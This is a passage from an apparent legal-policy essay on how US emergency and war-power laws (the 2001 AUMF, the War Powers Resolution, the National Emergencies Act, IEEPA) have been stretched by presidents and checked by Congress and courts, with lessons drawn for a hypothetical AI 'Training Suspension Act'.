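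That is much better evidence of consent than silence, because members knew how the executive was reading the law and voted on the text. But the provision was about detention, and another part of the same section said it was not meant to limit or expand the scope of the 2001 law, so members could vote for it whether they wanted a broad or a narrow reading.

### Groups formed after 2001

Al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, which operates from Yemen, took that name in 2009. The Obama administration used a two-part test to treat such groups as enemies under the 2001 authorization. Jeh Johnson, the Defense Department's general counsel, set out the test in 2012. An associated force had to be an organized, armed group that had entered the fight alongside al-Qaeda, and a co-belligerent in hostilities against the United States or its partners. Johnson's successor, Stephen Preston, endorsed the definition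 in a 2015 speech (Chesney 2015, *Steve Preston's Speech*). On this reasoning, it does not matter when a group was founded, since a state can also enter a war years after it began.

A war against a list of enemies does not necessarily end when the original enemies are beaten. In a November 2012 speech, Johnson described a tipping point at which the United States would have killed or captured so many of al-Qaeda's leaders that the armed conflict would be over. But the 2001 law contains no such test, and if new allies of al-Qaeda keep replacing defeated ones, that point may never come. Courts have also been unwilling to say when the conflict ends, and a federal appeals court held in 2010 that this decision belongs to the president and Congress.

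Outsiders also had little means of checking how officials applied the test. Bradley and Goldsmith cite the journalist Charlie Savage's account of a planned strike on al-Shabaab, an armed group in Somalia. The Pentagon's general counsel stopped the strike because he thought it fell outside the limits of "associated forces", then changed his mind about that after seeing new intelligence. The limit did restrain officials at least once, but the person applying it worked for the executive and relied on secret information, so nobody independent could judge which of his two views was right.

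The use of force under this interpretation grew. By April 2016, President Barack Obama had ordered about ten times as many drone strikes as Bush, and those strikes had killed about seven times as many people, according to averages of estimates by three nongovernmental organizations. The public can't easily tell where presidents have relied on the law. A 2018 White House update on the legal basis for US military operations has a section on the countries where US forces have fought, but also a classified annex.

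### The Islamic State

In May 2013, Obama said he wanted to refine and ultimately repeal the 2001 law. In August 2014, US aircraft began bombing the Islamic State (also called ISIS or ISIL), which had seized large parts of Iraq and Syria. The next month, the Obama administration announced that the 2001 law covered the campaign.

Johnson's test could not easily justify this, because the Islamic State was not fighting alongside al-Qaeda. The two had split publicly in February 2014 and were fighting each other in Syria. Government lawyers relied instead on the Islamic State's history. In the speech published by the Department of Defense (2015), Preston argued that it was the same organization that had joined bin Laden in 2004 as al-Qaeda in Iraq, and that the United States had been fighting it under the 2001 law ever since. In his view, a split among bin Laden's followers did not end the authority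 to fight either side, so the administration had not expanded the law.

This argument has some merit. It would be strange if a branch of al-Qaeda could gain legal protection by breaking with the group's leadership while continuing to attack Americans. But the connection to September 11 had become very weak. The Islamic State's predecessor joined al-Qaeda three years after the attacks, and the Islamic State had left before the bombing began and never did any of the things Congress listed.

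The Cato Institute objected that the Islamic State had neither carried out nor aided the attacks, nor harbored the attackers, and that bin Laden's chosen successor, Ayman al-Zawahiri, had repudiated it. Michael Glennon, a professor of international law, called the administration's reading of the authorization a "strained interpretation" in *Debating the Legality of the Post-9/11 'Forever War'* (Laub and Glennon) and argued that it defeated the framers' purposes. Goldsmith, whose earlier article had done much to support the idea of associated forces, later testified that the Islamic State was "not associated with either" al-Qaeda or the Taliban (U.S. House of Representatives 2021).

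The campaign fits Congress's purpose in 2001 if that purpose was to protect Americans from violent Islamist groups, but Congress had narrowed a draft written to serve a purpose of roughly that breadth. Officials facing an unforeseen danger can often claim that the legislature would have approved their action if asked. That claim is harder to make here, because Congress had been asked a closely related question and had said no.

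Many members of both parties opposed the Islamic State, so Obama might well have won a vote on fighting it, which makes the lack of a vote harder to excuse. An emergency may have justified the first strikes, but the campaign went on for years, and Congress met throughout. In 2014, a contributor to the website Just Security urged the administration to seek a law written specifically for the Islamic State. Human Rights First (2015) also wanted such a law, along with an end date for the 2001 law, which it said the government had stretched "far beyond its original purpose".

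Bradley and Goldsmith's 2016 article describes these changes without judging them. It mainly finds that most questions about the law's scope were still open when Bush left office, and that Obama's lawyers, the courts and Congress settled them between 2009 and 2016. It also argues that Obama's lawyers often resolved uncertainties in international law in ways that gave the president more freedom, though they presented that law as a constraint. On this account, the president's power under the law by 2016 had considerable official support, but most of that support came from interpretations of the law rather than from a new decision to go to war.

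### Whether Congress consented by paying

In 2016, Nathan Smith, an army captain deployed in the campaign against the Islamic State, sued President Obama, arguing that Congress had not authorized the campaign. Government lawyers replied that Congress had shown its approval by repeatedly funding it.

Bradley and Goldsmith counter this claim with a clause of the 1973 War Powers Resolution. The clause bars anyone from inferring authority to fight from a spending law unless that law specifically authorizes the fighting and states that it is intended to do so. It is an attempt at precommitment, since the Congress of 1973 foresaw that later members might pay for a war without deciding to approve it. A defender of the government can answer that one Congress cannot dictate how a later one expresses its agreement. The government could also say that it was using the spending laws only as evidence that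 Congress accepted its reading of the 2001 law, not as a separate authorization.

Even if those replies succeed in court, funding is weak evidence of consent. Members knew about the campaign, so the vote was stronger evidence than a legislature's silence about a secret order. But they voted on the money as part of large bills that also paid and equipped troops already in danger. A member who thought the war illegal might still vote yes so that soldiers would have ammunition, and so might a member who supported the war but wanted a new authorization with limits. Their votes would look the same as the vote of a member who thought the 2001 law was enough.

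Congress also approved the money in December 2014, months after the campaign began, so the approval could at most show that Congress accepted a campaign already under way. This is closer to Gross's ratification after the event, but Obama ran little risk of being refused, because refusing the money would have meant withdrawing forces mid-campaign.

A judge dismissed Smith's case in November 2016 without deciding whether Congress had authorized the war. The administration had argued that he lacked standing and that the question was political and for the other branches to settle. Courts have often taken this position on wars abroad, which leaves Congress as the main check on how presidents interpret the law it passed.

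### Why Congress didn't repeal the law

Obama sent Congress a draft authorization against the Islamic State in February 2015. It would have lasted three years and ruled out "enduring offensive ground combat operations". Some members thought it restricted the military too much and others thought it allowed too much. Neither chamber voted on it. The administration had already said it didn't need the vote. By October 2015, the White House press secretary was insisting that Congress had given its authority in 2001 and that there was "no debating that" (quoted by Cato). Members who stayed silent could let the war continue without being responsible for it if it went badly.

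Repealing the 2001 authorization was difficult because doing so without a replacement would have removed the main legal basis for operations already under way and for holding prisoners at Guantánamo. In September 2017, Senator Rand Paul proposed repealing it after six months, which would have given Congress time to write a new one. The Senate set his proposal aside by 61 votes to 36. He tried again in 2023 and lost by 86 to 9. Even if a majority had supported repeal, a president could have vetoed the bill.

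The 2001 law stayed in force because members of Congress could not agree on a replacement. If it had included a sunset clause, the same disagreement would have ended it, and a president who wanted to keep fighting would have had to accept some limits in exchange for votes. The operations would probably have continued in some form, but under a text chosen by the members in office at the time of renewal.

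Supporters of a new law also disagreed about how it should deal with enemies not yet known. Goldsmith, in *Reactions to Foreign Relations Committee Hearing on the AUMF*, defended a proposal to let the president add groups through an administrative process more open to Congress and the public. The Training Suspension Act has a similar clause, which would let the director lower the compute threshold by a published order. Daskal and Vladeck (2013), in *After the AUMF*, opposed replacing the 2001 law with such a general framework and thought Congress should instead authorize force against a particular group when it posed a serious enough threat.

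Requiring Congress to vote on each enemy seems the better rule for wars that last for years, because Congress has time to do so. Goldsmith's process would suit a danger that moves faster than Congress does, provided each addition to the list lapsed after a short period unless Congress approved it. Without that time limit, presidents could keep extending the list much as they extended the term "associated forces", though at least the public would know who was on it.

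Congress found it easier to repeal two other authorizations, both for wars with Iraq. The first, from 1991, authorized the war to drive Iraqi forces out of Kuwait. The second, the *Authorization for Use of Military Force Against Iraq Resolution of 2002*, authorized the war against Saddam Hussein's government. Presidents also used the 2002 law beyond that original purpose. Obama's lawyers cited it as a second basis for fighting the Islamic State in Iraq, and President Donald Trump's lawyers cited it to justify killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad in 2020. Veterans for Common Sense was among the groups still campaigning against such laws in June 2025, with its *Letter to Congressional Leadership Calling for Repeal of Legacy AUMFs* (2025). Congress repealed both Iraq authorizations in the defense act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025.

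By then, no major operation depended on either of them, so repealing them did not require withdrawing troops or writing a replacement. The same act left the 2001 authorization in force. That law has no end date, so it will remain in force until Congress passes another law to repeal it.

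## The War Powers Resolution and its sixty-day limit

The 2001 authorization stays in force unless Congress acts. The War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed over President Richard Nixon's veto in November 1973, sets the opposite default for wars that Congress has not approved. It requires the fighting to stop after about two months unless Congress votes for it, so members who oppose a war are supposed to be able to end it by doing nothing.

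### How the clock works

The Resolution requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities, and to report within 48 hours of doing so. *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (Anderson, 2026) explains that the sixty days run from the day the president submits that report or the day it is due, whichever comes first. A president who takes the full 48 hours therefore has 62 days from the start of the fighting. He can add up to 30 more by certifying that the troops need the time to withdraw safely. Congress can order the forces out sooner by a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass but the president doesn't sign.

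The Resolution states that it gives the president no new power, but people can easily read a time limit as permission to fight until it expires. When President Donald Trump reported new strikes on Iran in a letter to Congress in July 2026, The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026) described the letter as opening "a new 60-day window" for using the military without congressional approval.

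How the limit applies depends on the word "hostilities", which the Resolution doesn't define. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) quotes the House committee that chose the word because it was somewhat broader than "armed conflict". The committee meant it to include a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired but there was a clear and present danger of fighting. In 1975, the State Department's legal adviser told Congress he took it to mean a situation in which US units were "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with enemy units.

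The committee's reading is better evidence of what Congress agreed to, since the executive branch had opposed the law. But the law's text does not include the committee's explanation, and the president decides whether hostilities have begun or ended. He has the roles that the Training Suspension Act gives to the minister and the director.

### Why a majority is no longer enough

Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya, had overstayed his US visa, and immigration officials decided to let him stay. The House of Representatives voted by itself to reverse that decision, as immigration law then allowed. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the House couldn't do this because a vote that changes someone's legal rights is legislation, which both chambers must pass and present to the president, who may veto it.

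Most lawyers think Congress can no longer use a concurrent resolution to order forces home, because it passes both chambers without going to the president. Congress responded by creating fast procedures for joint resolutions, which do go to the president and need two-thirds of each chamber if he vetoes them. A president can therefore continue an unauthorized war with the support of 34 senators, although he would have needed a majority in both chambers to get it authorized.

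In 2019, Congress passed a joint resolution to end US involvement in the war in Yemen. US forces had been helping a Saudi-led coalition fight the Houthi movement there by providing intelligence and, until November 2018, refueling its aircraft. The Senate approved the resolution by 54 to 46 and the House by 247 to 175, but Trump vetoed it on April 16. He said it was unnecessary because, apart from operations against al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, US forces were not engaged in hostilities in Yemen, and he called it a dangerous attempt to weaken his constitutional authority. The Senate voted 53 to 45 to override the veto, well short of the required two-thirds.

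### Kosovo and Libya

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on March 24, 1999, to stop its attacks on ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. The campaign lasted 78 days, according to the Washington Examiner's *The long unanswered question of the War Powers Act's constitutionality*. In late April, the House rejected a declaration of war, refused to order a withdrawal, and failed to authorize the air campaign in a 213 to 213 tie. In May, Congress passed emergency funding for the campaign.

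In an opinion issued after the war, the Justice Department concluded that this funding had authorized the bombing to continue past the sixtieth day. It argued that the Resolution's clause on spending laws didn't prevent this, because one Congress can't bind a later one in this way. That may be right as constitutional law, but the funding is even weaker evidence of consent than the funding of the campaign against the Islamic State, because a House vote to authorize the Kosovo campaign had failed only weeks before Congress passed the funding.

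In Libya, President Barack Obama's lawyers denied that there were hostilities. US aircraft began striking Libyan forces on March 19, 2011, under a United Nations resolution to protect civilians, and the bombing continued after the sixty days ran out on May 20. In June, Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told the Senate that the operation fell outside the Resolution because it was limited in four ways. He said US forces were mainly supporting their NATO allies. No US troops were on the ground, and US forces faced little danger. The fighting was unlikely to escalate. The US was also using limited means, mostly strikes on air defenses and occasional drone attacks.

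The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which normally settles such questions for the executive branch, had disagreed with Koh's reading that the Libya operation did not constitute hostilities. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee also disagreed, and approved a bill stating that it did. Koh's reading is defensible if the purpose of the Resolution was to keep presidents from drawing American soldiers into another Vietnam, but if the purpose was to let Congress decide whether the country goes to war, it shouldn't matter that nearly all the people in danger were Libyan.

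### Drug boats and Venezuela

The Trump administration later used a simpler version of Koh's argument. In September 2025, it began destroying boats in the Caribbean that it said were carrying drugs, and it reported the first strike to Congress. In November, when sixty days had passed, an official told the Washington Post that the campaign did not amount to hostilities. Drones carried out most of the strikes, and the crews of the boats were too far away to endanger any Americans.

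This argument relies on only one of the four limits that Koh had combined. It would exempt a bombing campaign of any size or length, as long as the enemy couldn't shoot back. Just Security points out that the administration had no apparent reason to report the first strike unless it was hostilities. If it was, the administration stopped classifying the same kind of attack in the same waters as hostilities just as the deadline arrived.

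A short operation can avoid the limit without any legal argument. On January 3, 2026, US forces bombed targets in Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, within hours. Congress had not authorized the raid, but it was over well before the sixtieth day. Later that month, Senate Republicans dismissed a resolution against further attacks, arguing that no hostilities were under way. Vice President JD Vance broke a 50–50 tie in their favor.

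### Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Trump reported the attack to Congress on March 2, so the sixty-day limit fell on May 1. Trump ordered a ceasefire in early April. The day before the deadline, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that the clock "pauses or stops in a ceasefire", according to CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"* (2026). On May 1, Trump wrote to Congress that there had been no exchange of fire since April 7 and that the hostilities had "terminated".

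The facts did not support the argument in Trump's letter. US forces had been blockading Iranian ports since April 13, and a blockade is traditionally an act of war. On April 19, a US destroyer had fired into the engine room of an Iranian ship, the *Touska*, and marines had seized the ship. The Resolution also covers situations in which hostilities are clearly imminent, and Trump was threatening to resume the bombing. Jack Goldsmith, whose work on the 2001 law had often supported broad presidential power, rejected the letter's argument in Executive Functions' *Trump's Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy*. He thought it wasn't crazy because earlier presidents had also stretched the word "hostilities".

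One of their methods was to divide a long conflict into short ones. When US and Iranian forces fought in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988, President Ronald Reagan reported each clash separately and sometimes told Congress that he considered the matter closed, so no clash reached its sixtieth day. President Joe Biden did much the same with strikes on Iran-backed militias in 2023 and 2024. Brian Finucane, who co-wrote the Just Security article, calls this "salami slicing". Trump's version was harder to defend because the blockade was continuous and he hadn't publicly filed separate reports on incidents such as the seizure of the *Touska*.

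On June 23, Congress tried the method that *Chadha* had undermined. The Senate voted 50 to 48 for a concurrent resolution, already passed by the House, that directed Trump to remove US forces from hostilities with Iran. Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, reported this as the first time both chambers had given a president such a direction since 1973. More precisely, it was the first time they had done so by concurrent resolution, because the Yemen measure had also passed both chambers. The White House replied that the resolution had no legal force and that the hostilities had ended in April. The next day, the Senate rejected a similar joint resolution, which would have bound Trump if it had become law.

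The ceasefire collapsed in July. After US strikes on July 7, Trump sent Congress a new report dated July 10 that suggested open-ended operations, according to Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026). Under the administration's theory, this started another sixty-day clock. At a hearing reported in IANS's *Trump's Iran war authority faces scrutiny* (2026), Senator Lisa Murkowski, a Republican, objected that a president could "extinguish the war powers clock just at the moment that it becomes legally inconvenient". She also asked whether the administration would treat a vote for its $87.6 billion funding request as authorization, as the Justice Department had done with Kosovo. Hegseth said he would ask his lawyers, and added that the president's own constitutional powers were enough.

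The second period ended around September 8, and the fighting continued. That month, Vance said he "wouldn't call it a war right now". Trump said he called it a military conflict because with a war "you are supposed to get approval", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump calls it a war, then a 'military conflict.'* (2026). In November, US forces struck Iran's Qeshm Island, and officials called the strikes defensive. Earlier administrations had argued that the sixty-day clock does not start when troops on a lawful mission only return fire, because those troops have not been "introduced" into hostilities.

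The Training Suspension Act has the same gap. An order under it lapses after 30 days, but the minister can issue another the next day, based on a new certificate about another copy of the same model. A drafter could close the gap by requiring parliament's approval for any second order against the same developer within a year. An automatic limit is only as effective as the rule for restarting it, and someone other than the official it restrains should apply that rule.

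### Why judges stayed out

Members of Congress sued over both Kosovo and Libya. In the Kosovo case, *Campbell v. Clinton*, a federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that they had no standing, meaning no injury of their own that entitled them to sue. The court said Congress had ample means to stop the war, since it could forbid the war by law or refuse to fund it. A judge dismissed the Libya case in 2011, also for lack of standing. Other judges have dismissed such disputes as political questions.

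The court's reasoning in *Campbell* gives little help to a congressional majority that opposes a war. The majority can pass a law against the war, but a president who wants to go on fighting will veto it. It can refuse new money without the two-thirds vote needed to override a veto, but the troops may be able to continue on money that Congress has already approved.

Anderson thinks a lawsuit has become somewhat more likely to succeed. Judges have often suggested that they might step in if a president clearly defied Congress as a whole, not just some of its members. In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), the Supreme Court also said that courts should decide whether a president's actions violate a statute, even in foreign affairs. Soldiers sent to fight may have standing where members of Congress don't, although Captain Smith's suit over the fight against the Islamic State failed.

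The June 2026 resolution is the best evidence of defiance anyone has yet been able to offer a court. In July, Representative Gregory Meeks proposed that the House sue Trump to enforce it, according to Common Dreams' *'We Are in a Constitutional Crisis'* (2026). The Republican speaker showed no interest, but Democrats won the House in November and could authorize a lawsuit in January without the consent of the Senate or the president. A court would still have to decide whether the resolution has any legal effect after *Chadha*. It might find that the resolution can't bind the president but proves that Congress objects.

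### Whether the Resolution still restrains presidents

Trump told reporters on May 1 that every other president had considered the Resolution "totally unconstitutional". That is not true of the sixty-day limit, which the Office of Legal Counsel accepted in 1980 as generally constitutional. But in his letter to Congress that day, Trump claimed to have met the deadline and didn't challenge it. Goldsmith infers that Trump feared the reaction in Congress. He argues that the Resolution still matters a little, because it gives critics a date to organize around and lets even a minority force votes. Anderson adds that presidents adjust the pace and scope of operations so that they can claim to comply.

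The 1983 deployment to Lebanon is the best evidence for this defense. Reagan had sent US Marines there on a supposedly peaceful mission, and in August hostile fire killed some of them. Congress then passed a law that declared the sixty-day clock had started but authorized the mission for another 18 months. Reagan disputed that the clock had started, but by signing the law he accepted a time limit that Congress had written.

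The later cases are less encouraging. The Kosovo campaign ran past the sixtieth day without visible change. In Libya, the United States had handed the lead to NATO by early April, and Koh's argument depended on that smaller role. But Obama had other reasons to limit American involvement and keep ground troops out, including public weariness with the Iraq war, so it is hard to say how much the Resolution contributed.

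The deadline worried some Republicans during the Iran war. Senator John Curtis said he would not support funding past the sixtieth day "without Congress weighing in" (Reason, *Trump Had 60 Days To End the Iran War*, 2026). According to *Trump seeks to deflate Iran authorization push* (Everett, 2026), Trump's letter seemed designed to sideline senators who wanted a vote on authorizing the war. The deadline may also have given Trump a reason to keep the ceasefire through May, though he was negotiating with Iran at the time and might have kept it anyway. The deadline didn't stop him from resuming the war in July.

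The Resolution may shape military operations in a way the 1973 Congress would have disliked. The official readings of "hostilities" favor drones over soldiers and a series of short attacks over a long campaign. Those choices protect American troops, which was part of the Resolution's purpose, but they also make it easier to use force without asking Congress.

The forced votes at least showed the public where each member stood. Republicans lost both chambers in the November 3 elections, and Vance wrote that "the reason we lost is the war" (Weiss, 2026, *Senate rejects measure restricting Trump's authority to launch further Iran strikes*). But four of the five House Republicans on the ballot who had voted in September to end the war lost, so voters did not obviously reward dissent. On November 19, the Senate rejected the resolution those House Republicans had supported, 51 to 48. Senator Thom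 Tillis, who had supported a similar resolution in September, voted no and called this one "just a statement from Congress" (CBS News, *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*).

Just Security proposes that Congress define "hostilities", shorten the deadline and cut off funding automatically once the deadline passes. The cutoff seems the most useful of these changes, because Congress wouldn't have to pass another bill to stop the spending. But the president can veto a bill that takes away presidential power. According to Outlook India's *Senate Blocks Iran War Powers Resolution 51-48*, Democrats will have 56 senators in January and a projected 258 representatives. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 32 in the House. A legislature that hasn't yet granted an emergency power can limit it much more easily, because it can refuse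 to pass the law until the limits are included.

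## The US National Emergencies Act: the president declares and acts

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 was Congress's attempt to limit emergency powers it had already granted. In 1970, Senator Frank Church wanted to stop President Nixon from spending public money on the war in Cambodia. The defense secretary replied that the Pentagon could pay for ground operations under the Feed and Forage Act, a Civil War-era law that let the cavalry buy feed for its horses if its money ran out while Congress was away. According to The Conference Board's *National Emergencies*, a Senate committee that Church co-chaired then found 470 emergency powers that Congress had given presidents over half a century and never taken back.

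The committee also found four emergencies still in force, including one that Franklin Roosevelt declared over the banks in 1933, as Little recounts on the History Channel's website. The 1976 Act ended all four and set rules for new ones.

### How the Act works

The president declares a national emergency and names the laws he intends to use. The Act doesn't define an emergency. The declaration unlocks powers in other statutes. The Brennan Center has identified 137 of them, and another 13 that only Congress can unlock by declaring an emergency. Some of these powers have conditions of their own, but according to *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond 2026), nearly 100 require only the declaration.

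An emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a renewal notice in the preceding 90 days and sends it to Congress. This resembles a sunset clause, except that the president both uses the power and renews it. The first emergency under the Act, which President Carter declared over the Iranian hostage crisis in 1979, has now lasted more than four decades. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* notes that another emergency concerning Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late, and that two others seem never to have been renewed or ended.

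The Act also says that every six months, each chamber of Congress "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending an emergency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act*, both chambers have treated this vote as optional. Congress could originally end an emergency by concurrent resolution, but after *Chadha* it needs a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

Presidents had declared 91 emergencies as of June 24, 2026, according to the Brennan Center. *National Emergencies, and More from CRS* (Aftergood 2019) reported 30 in force in February 2019, and the Conference Board counted 52 in June 2025. All but three of the 52 relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that presidents mostly use for sanctions.

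### When the user is the certifier

The Training Suspension Act has a director who certifies the trigger and a minister who acts on the certificate. Under the National Emergencies Act, the president does both. This can cause trouble even if he is honest, because if he thinks a policy is urgently needed, he will easily persuade himself that the country is in an emergency without it.

President Trump declared an energy emergency on January 20, 2025, saying that the country produced too little energy. Federal agencies then relied on the declaration to keep coal plants open and shorten environmental reviews. Diamond calls this perhaps the clearest abuse of emergency powers for domestic policy, since the same administration was trying to stop wind farm construction. A defender might reasonably argue that wind power is too unreliable to help, but Trump didn't have to examine that claim before declaring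 a shortage, as a certifier with no stake in the policy would have. He renewed the emergency a year later without further explanation.

Diamond also found that Trump issued about as many emergency orders outside IEEPA in one year as any of his recent predecessors had in a whole presidency. The measure is crude because it counts executive orders and proclamations that contain the word "emergency", and a single emergency can produce many of them.

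The usual argument for letting the president certify is that he can act within hours and has the best information. This is persuasive for an attack or an epidemic, but much less so for a condition that has lasted for years and that Congress has already debated.

### The border wall

In February 2019, after Congress had debated the border wall and refused to pay for most of it, President Trump declared an emergency at the border with Mexico. To fund the wall, he used a law that lets the government spend military construction funds in a national emergency, under certain conditions. Congress voted to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed the resolution. Attempts to override his vetoes that year won majorities of 248 to 181 in the House and 53 to 36 in the Senate, short of the two-thirds required. The Cato Institute cites these votes as evidence of how little Congress could do.

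In these votes, only 42 percent of representatives and 40 percent of senators supported the president. He still kept the emergency in place, because his opponents needed a two-thirds majority to end it.

The president used an old, general permission to get around Congress's recent and specific refusal to fund the wall. Members had spent weeks focused mainly on the wall before refusing the money, while those who passed the military construction law had never considered one. Advance consent is supposed to stand in for a vote when the legislature can't hold one in time, but Congress had already voted on the wall money.

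The emergency ended only when President Biden took office and terminated it, and Trump declared a new one on his first day back in office. Congress can end an emergency when the president doesn't resist. In 2023 it passed a resolution to end the COVID-19 emergency, and Biden signed it.

### Tariffs under a sanctions law

IEEPA has a narrower trigger than the National Emergencies Act. The president must declare an emergency and identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes mainly from abroad. Congress wrote the law partly because presidents had stretched its predecessor, the Trading with the Enemy Act. A House committee complained in 1977 that presidents had turned part of that act into "something quite different from what was envisioned in 1917".

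In early 2025, Trump declared that drug trafficking was such a threat and imposed tariffs of 25 percent on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10 percent on most goods from China. In April he declared another emergency over trade deficits and set a tariff of at least 10 percent on imports from every trading partner. Within days, the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. No president had used IEEPA for tariffs before. The government collected more than $200 billion before the courts stopped the tariffs, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

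On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6 to 3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorize tariffs. The administration had relied on the power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that a tariff is a tax, and that the government could not name another statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. When Congress lets presidents set tariffs, it uses words like "duty" and usually caps the rate or duration. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the administration's reading would have made the law partly unconstitutional.

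The best argument that IEEPA authorizes tariffs is that it lets the president ban imports altogether, so it would be odd if he couldn't take the milder step of taxing them. Roberts replied that tariffs, however mild, are a different kind of power because they raise revenue. This seems right, because tariffs, unlike import bans, would let a president raise money without Congress and so escape one of its main controls over him.

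The reply matters for the Training Suspension Act, which lets the minister halt a training run but not order a smaller remedy. She might argue that a power to halt includes a power to let the run continue if the developer pays for a government monitoring center. She would probably lose under the Court's reasoning. A parliament that wants graduated remedies like those Rasser proposes should list each of them.

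The administration also relied on history. In 1975, an appeals court upheld Nixon's limited import surcharge under the same words in the Trading with the Enemy Act, and Congress reused those words two years later, apparently knowing of the case. Roberts thought that one narrow decision by a specialized court was too little to show that Congress had adopted the court's reading. The rule he applied about legislative silence is sensible, because members may copy an old phrase simply to avoid reopening an argument about it.

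### The major questions doctrine

Roberts gave a second reason, which only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined. Under the major questions doctrine, when the executive claims a large and new power, it must point to clear authorization from Congress, not just a possible reading of ambiguous text. Courts consider the claim's cost, its political importance and whether anyone has made it before. In 2023, for example, the Court refused to read a power to "waive or modify" student loan rules in an emergency as a power to cancel $430 billion of debt.

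The tariffs were an easy case under this test, since the administration itself said they would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion. But the administration argued that the doctrine shouldn't apply to emergency laws, because Congress writes them broadly to cover what it can't foresee. Judge Richard Taranto had made a similar point in his dissent in the lower court. According to The Daily Signal's *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court’s Tariff Ruling*, he called IEEPA an "eyes-open" grant of broad emergency authority.

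Roberts rejected the exception. He quoted Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", and argued that a law about major problems doesn't necessarily grant every major power that might help solve them.

Taranto's argument has some force when an official must act before a legislature can meet. A court that strictly required clear wording would then be punishing the legislature for failing to predict the emergency. The argument is weak for tariffs that ran for most of a year while Congress was in session. Courts could reasonably demand clearer authority as an emergency goes on, though the doctrine doesn't currently work that way.

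It is also unclear how much of the doctrine survived. Justice Elena Kagan and two other justices agreed about the tariffs but said ordinary statutory interpretation was enough to decide the case. Gorsuch replied that the Court's liberals had read equally broad words generously in cases about evictions, vaccines and student debt. According to The Regulatory Review, the doctrine now looks "more tenuous", and Venable (2026) lists as unsettled whether it is a firm rule requiring a clear statement or one tool of interpretation among others. Someone drafting an AI law can avoid the question by explicitly naming any drastic power it grants, such as the power to shut down a model that millions of people use, rather than relying on the word "regulate".

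### What judges leave alone

The tariff ruling decided what the president may do under IEEPA once he has declared an emergency, but not whether trade deficits were an emergency. The administration argued that no court could review that declaration, and Roberts noted the claim but did not rule on it. Trump ended the IEEPA tariffs after the ruling, but on March 24, 2026, he renewed the trade-deficit emergency for another year. He can still use it to take other measures under IEEPA.

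He also invoked Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which no president had used before, according to the blog Textiles and Trade (2026). Section 122 allows import duties to deal with "large and serious" balance-of-payments deficits, but caps them at 15 percent and 150 days. People disagree about what a balance-of-payments deficit is, but the cap and time limit restrict the damage if a president invokes the section on doubtful grounds.

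Courts often treat a challenge to the declaration itself as a political question. Diamond explains that this matters most for powers with no conditions of their own. For instance, the energy emergency made available a waiver in the Defense Production Act that removes limits on the president's authority to direct investment in domestic industry. The waiver requires only a declared emergency, so if judges won't examine the declaration, the statute gives them no other standard to apply.

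Diamond wants judges to take a "harder look" at emergency actions when an administration has misled them or invoked doubtful emergencies. They would hold hearings on the evidence and ask whether the stated reason is a pretext. There is some precedent under a different law. A judge appointed by Trump blocked his use of the National Guard in Oregon because the president's determination was "simply untethered to facts". But Diamond's approach would require judges to decide which administrations deserve suspicion. It would be cleaner for Congress to define an emergency and require written findings, which a court could compare with the definition whoever was president.

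### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman's 2004 proposal would let the president declare an emergency but not renew it. After a terrorist attack, the president could act alone for about a week, or until Congress could meet. Congress could then approve the emergency for two or three months by a simple majority. Each two-month extension would need a larger share of the vote than the one before, up to 80 percent.

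| Vote | Share needed | House (435 members) | Senate (100 members) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First approval | More than half | 218 | 51 |
| First extension | 60 percent | 261 | 60 |
| Second extension | 70 percent | 305 | 70 |
| Every later extension | 80 percent | 348 | 80 |

After six or seven months, 88 representatives or 21 senators could end the emergency by voting no. Under the present law, opponents need 290 representatives and 67 senators to override a veto. The president would know from the start that a modest minority could soon stop him, so he would have a reason to plan for the emergency's end.

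Under Ackerman's scheme, the border-wall emergency would almost certainly have failed at the first vote. The trade-deficit emergency might have passed it, but by the summer of 2025 Trump would have needed the votes of 60 senators, and his party had 53. The scheme suits sanctions badly because, if it applied to all 52 emergencies in force in June 2025, each chamber would have to hold 312 votes a year, mostly on measures that hardly anyone opposes. But Ackerman designed it for terrorism, and Congress could put long-running sanctions into ordinary law instead.

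A frightened legislature would meet every one of these thresholds. The nearly unanimous votes for force in September 2001 would have met them all. Ackerman answers that the hardest votes come months later, when people are calmer. They often will be, but members may still fear being blamed for the next attack. In 2023 the Senate voted by a wide margin against repealing the 2001 authorization. That doesn't prove that 80 senators would have approved an extension, but it does suggest that requiring rising majorities is a weaker check than it appears.

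A president could also restart the sequence in the table by declaring a new emergency. In 2012, President Obama declared an emergency that protected the same Russian property as a 2000 emergency, then let the older one expire. He had no need to avoid a vote, but under Ackerman's rules another president might. As with the sixty-day clock, the statute would need a rule against restarting. It could treat a second declaration about substantially the same danger as an extension of the first.

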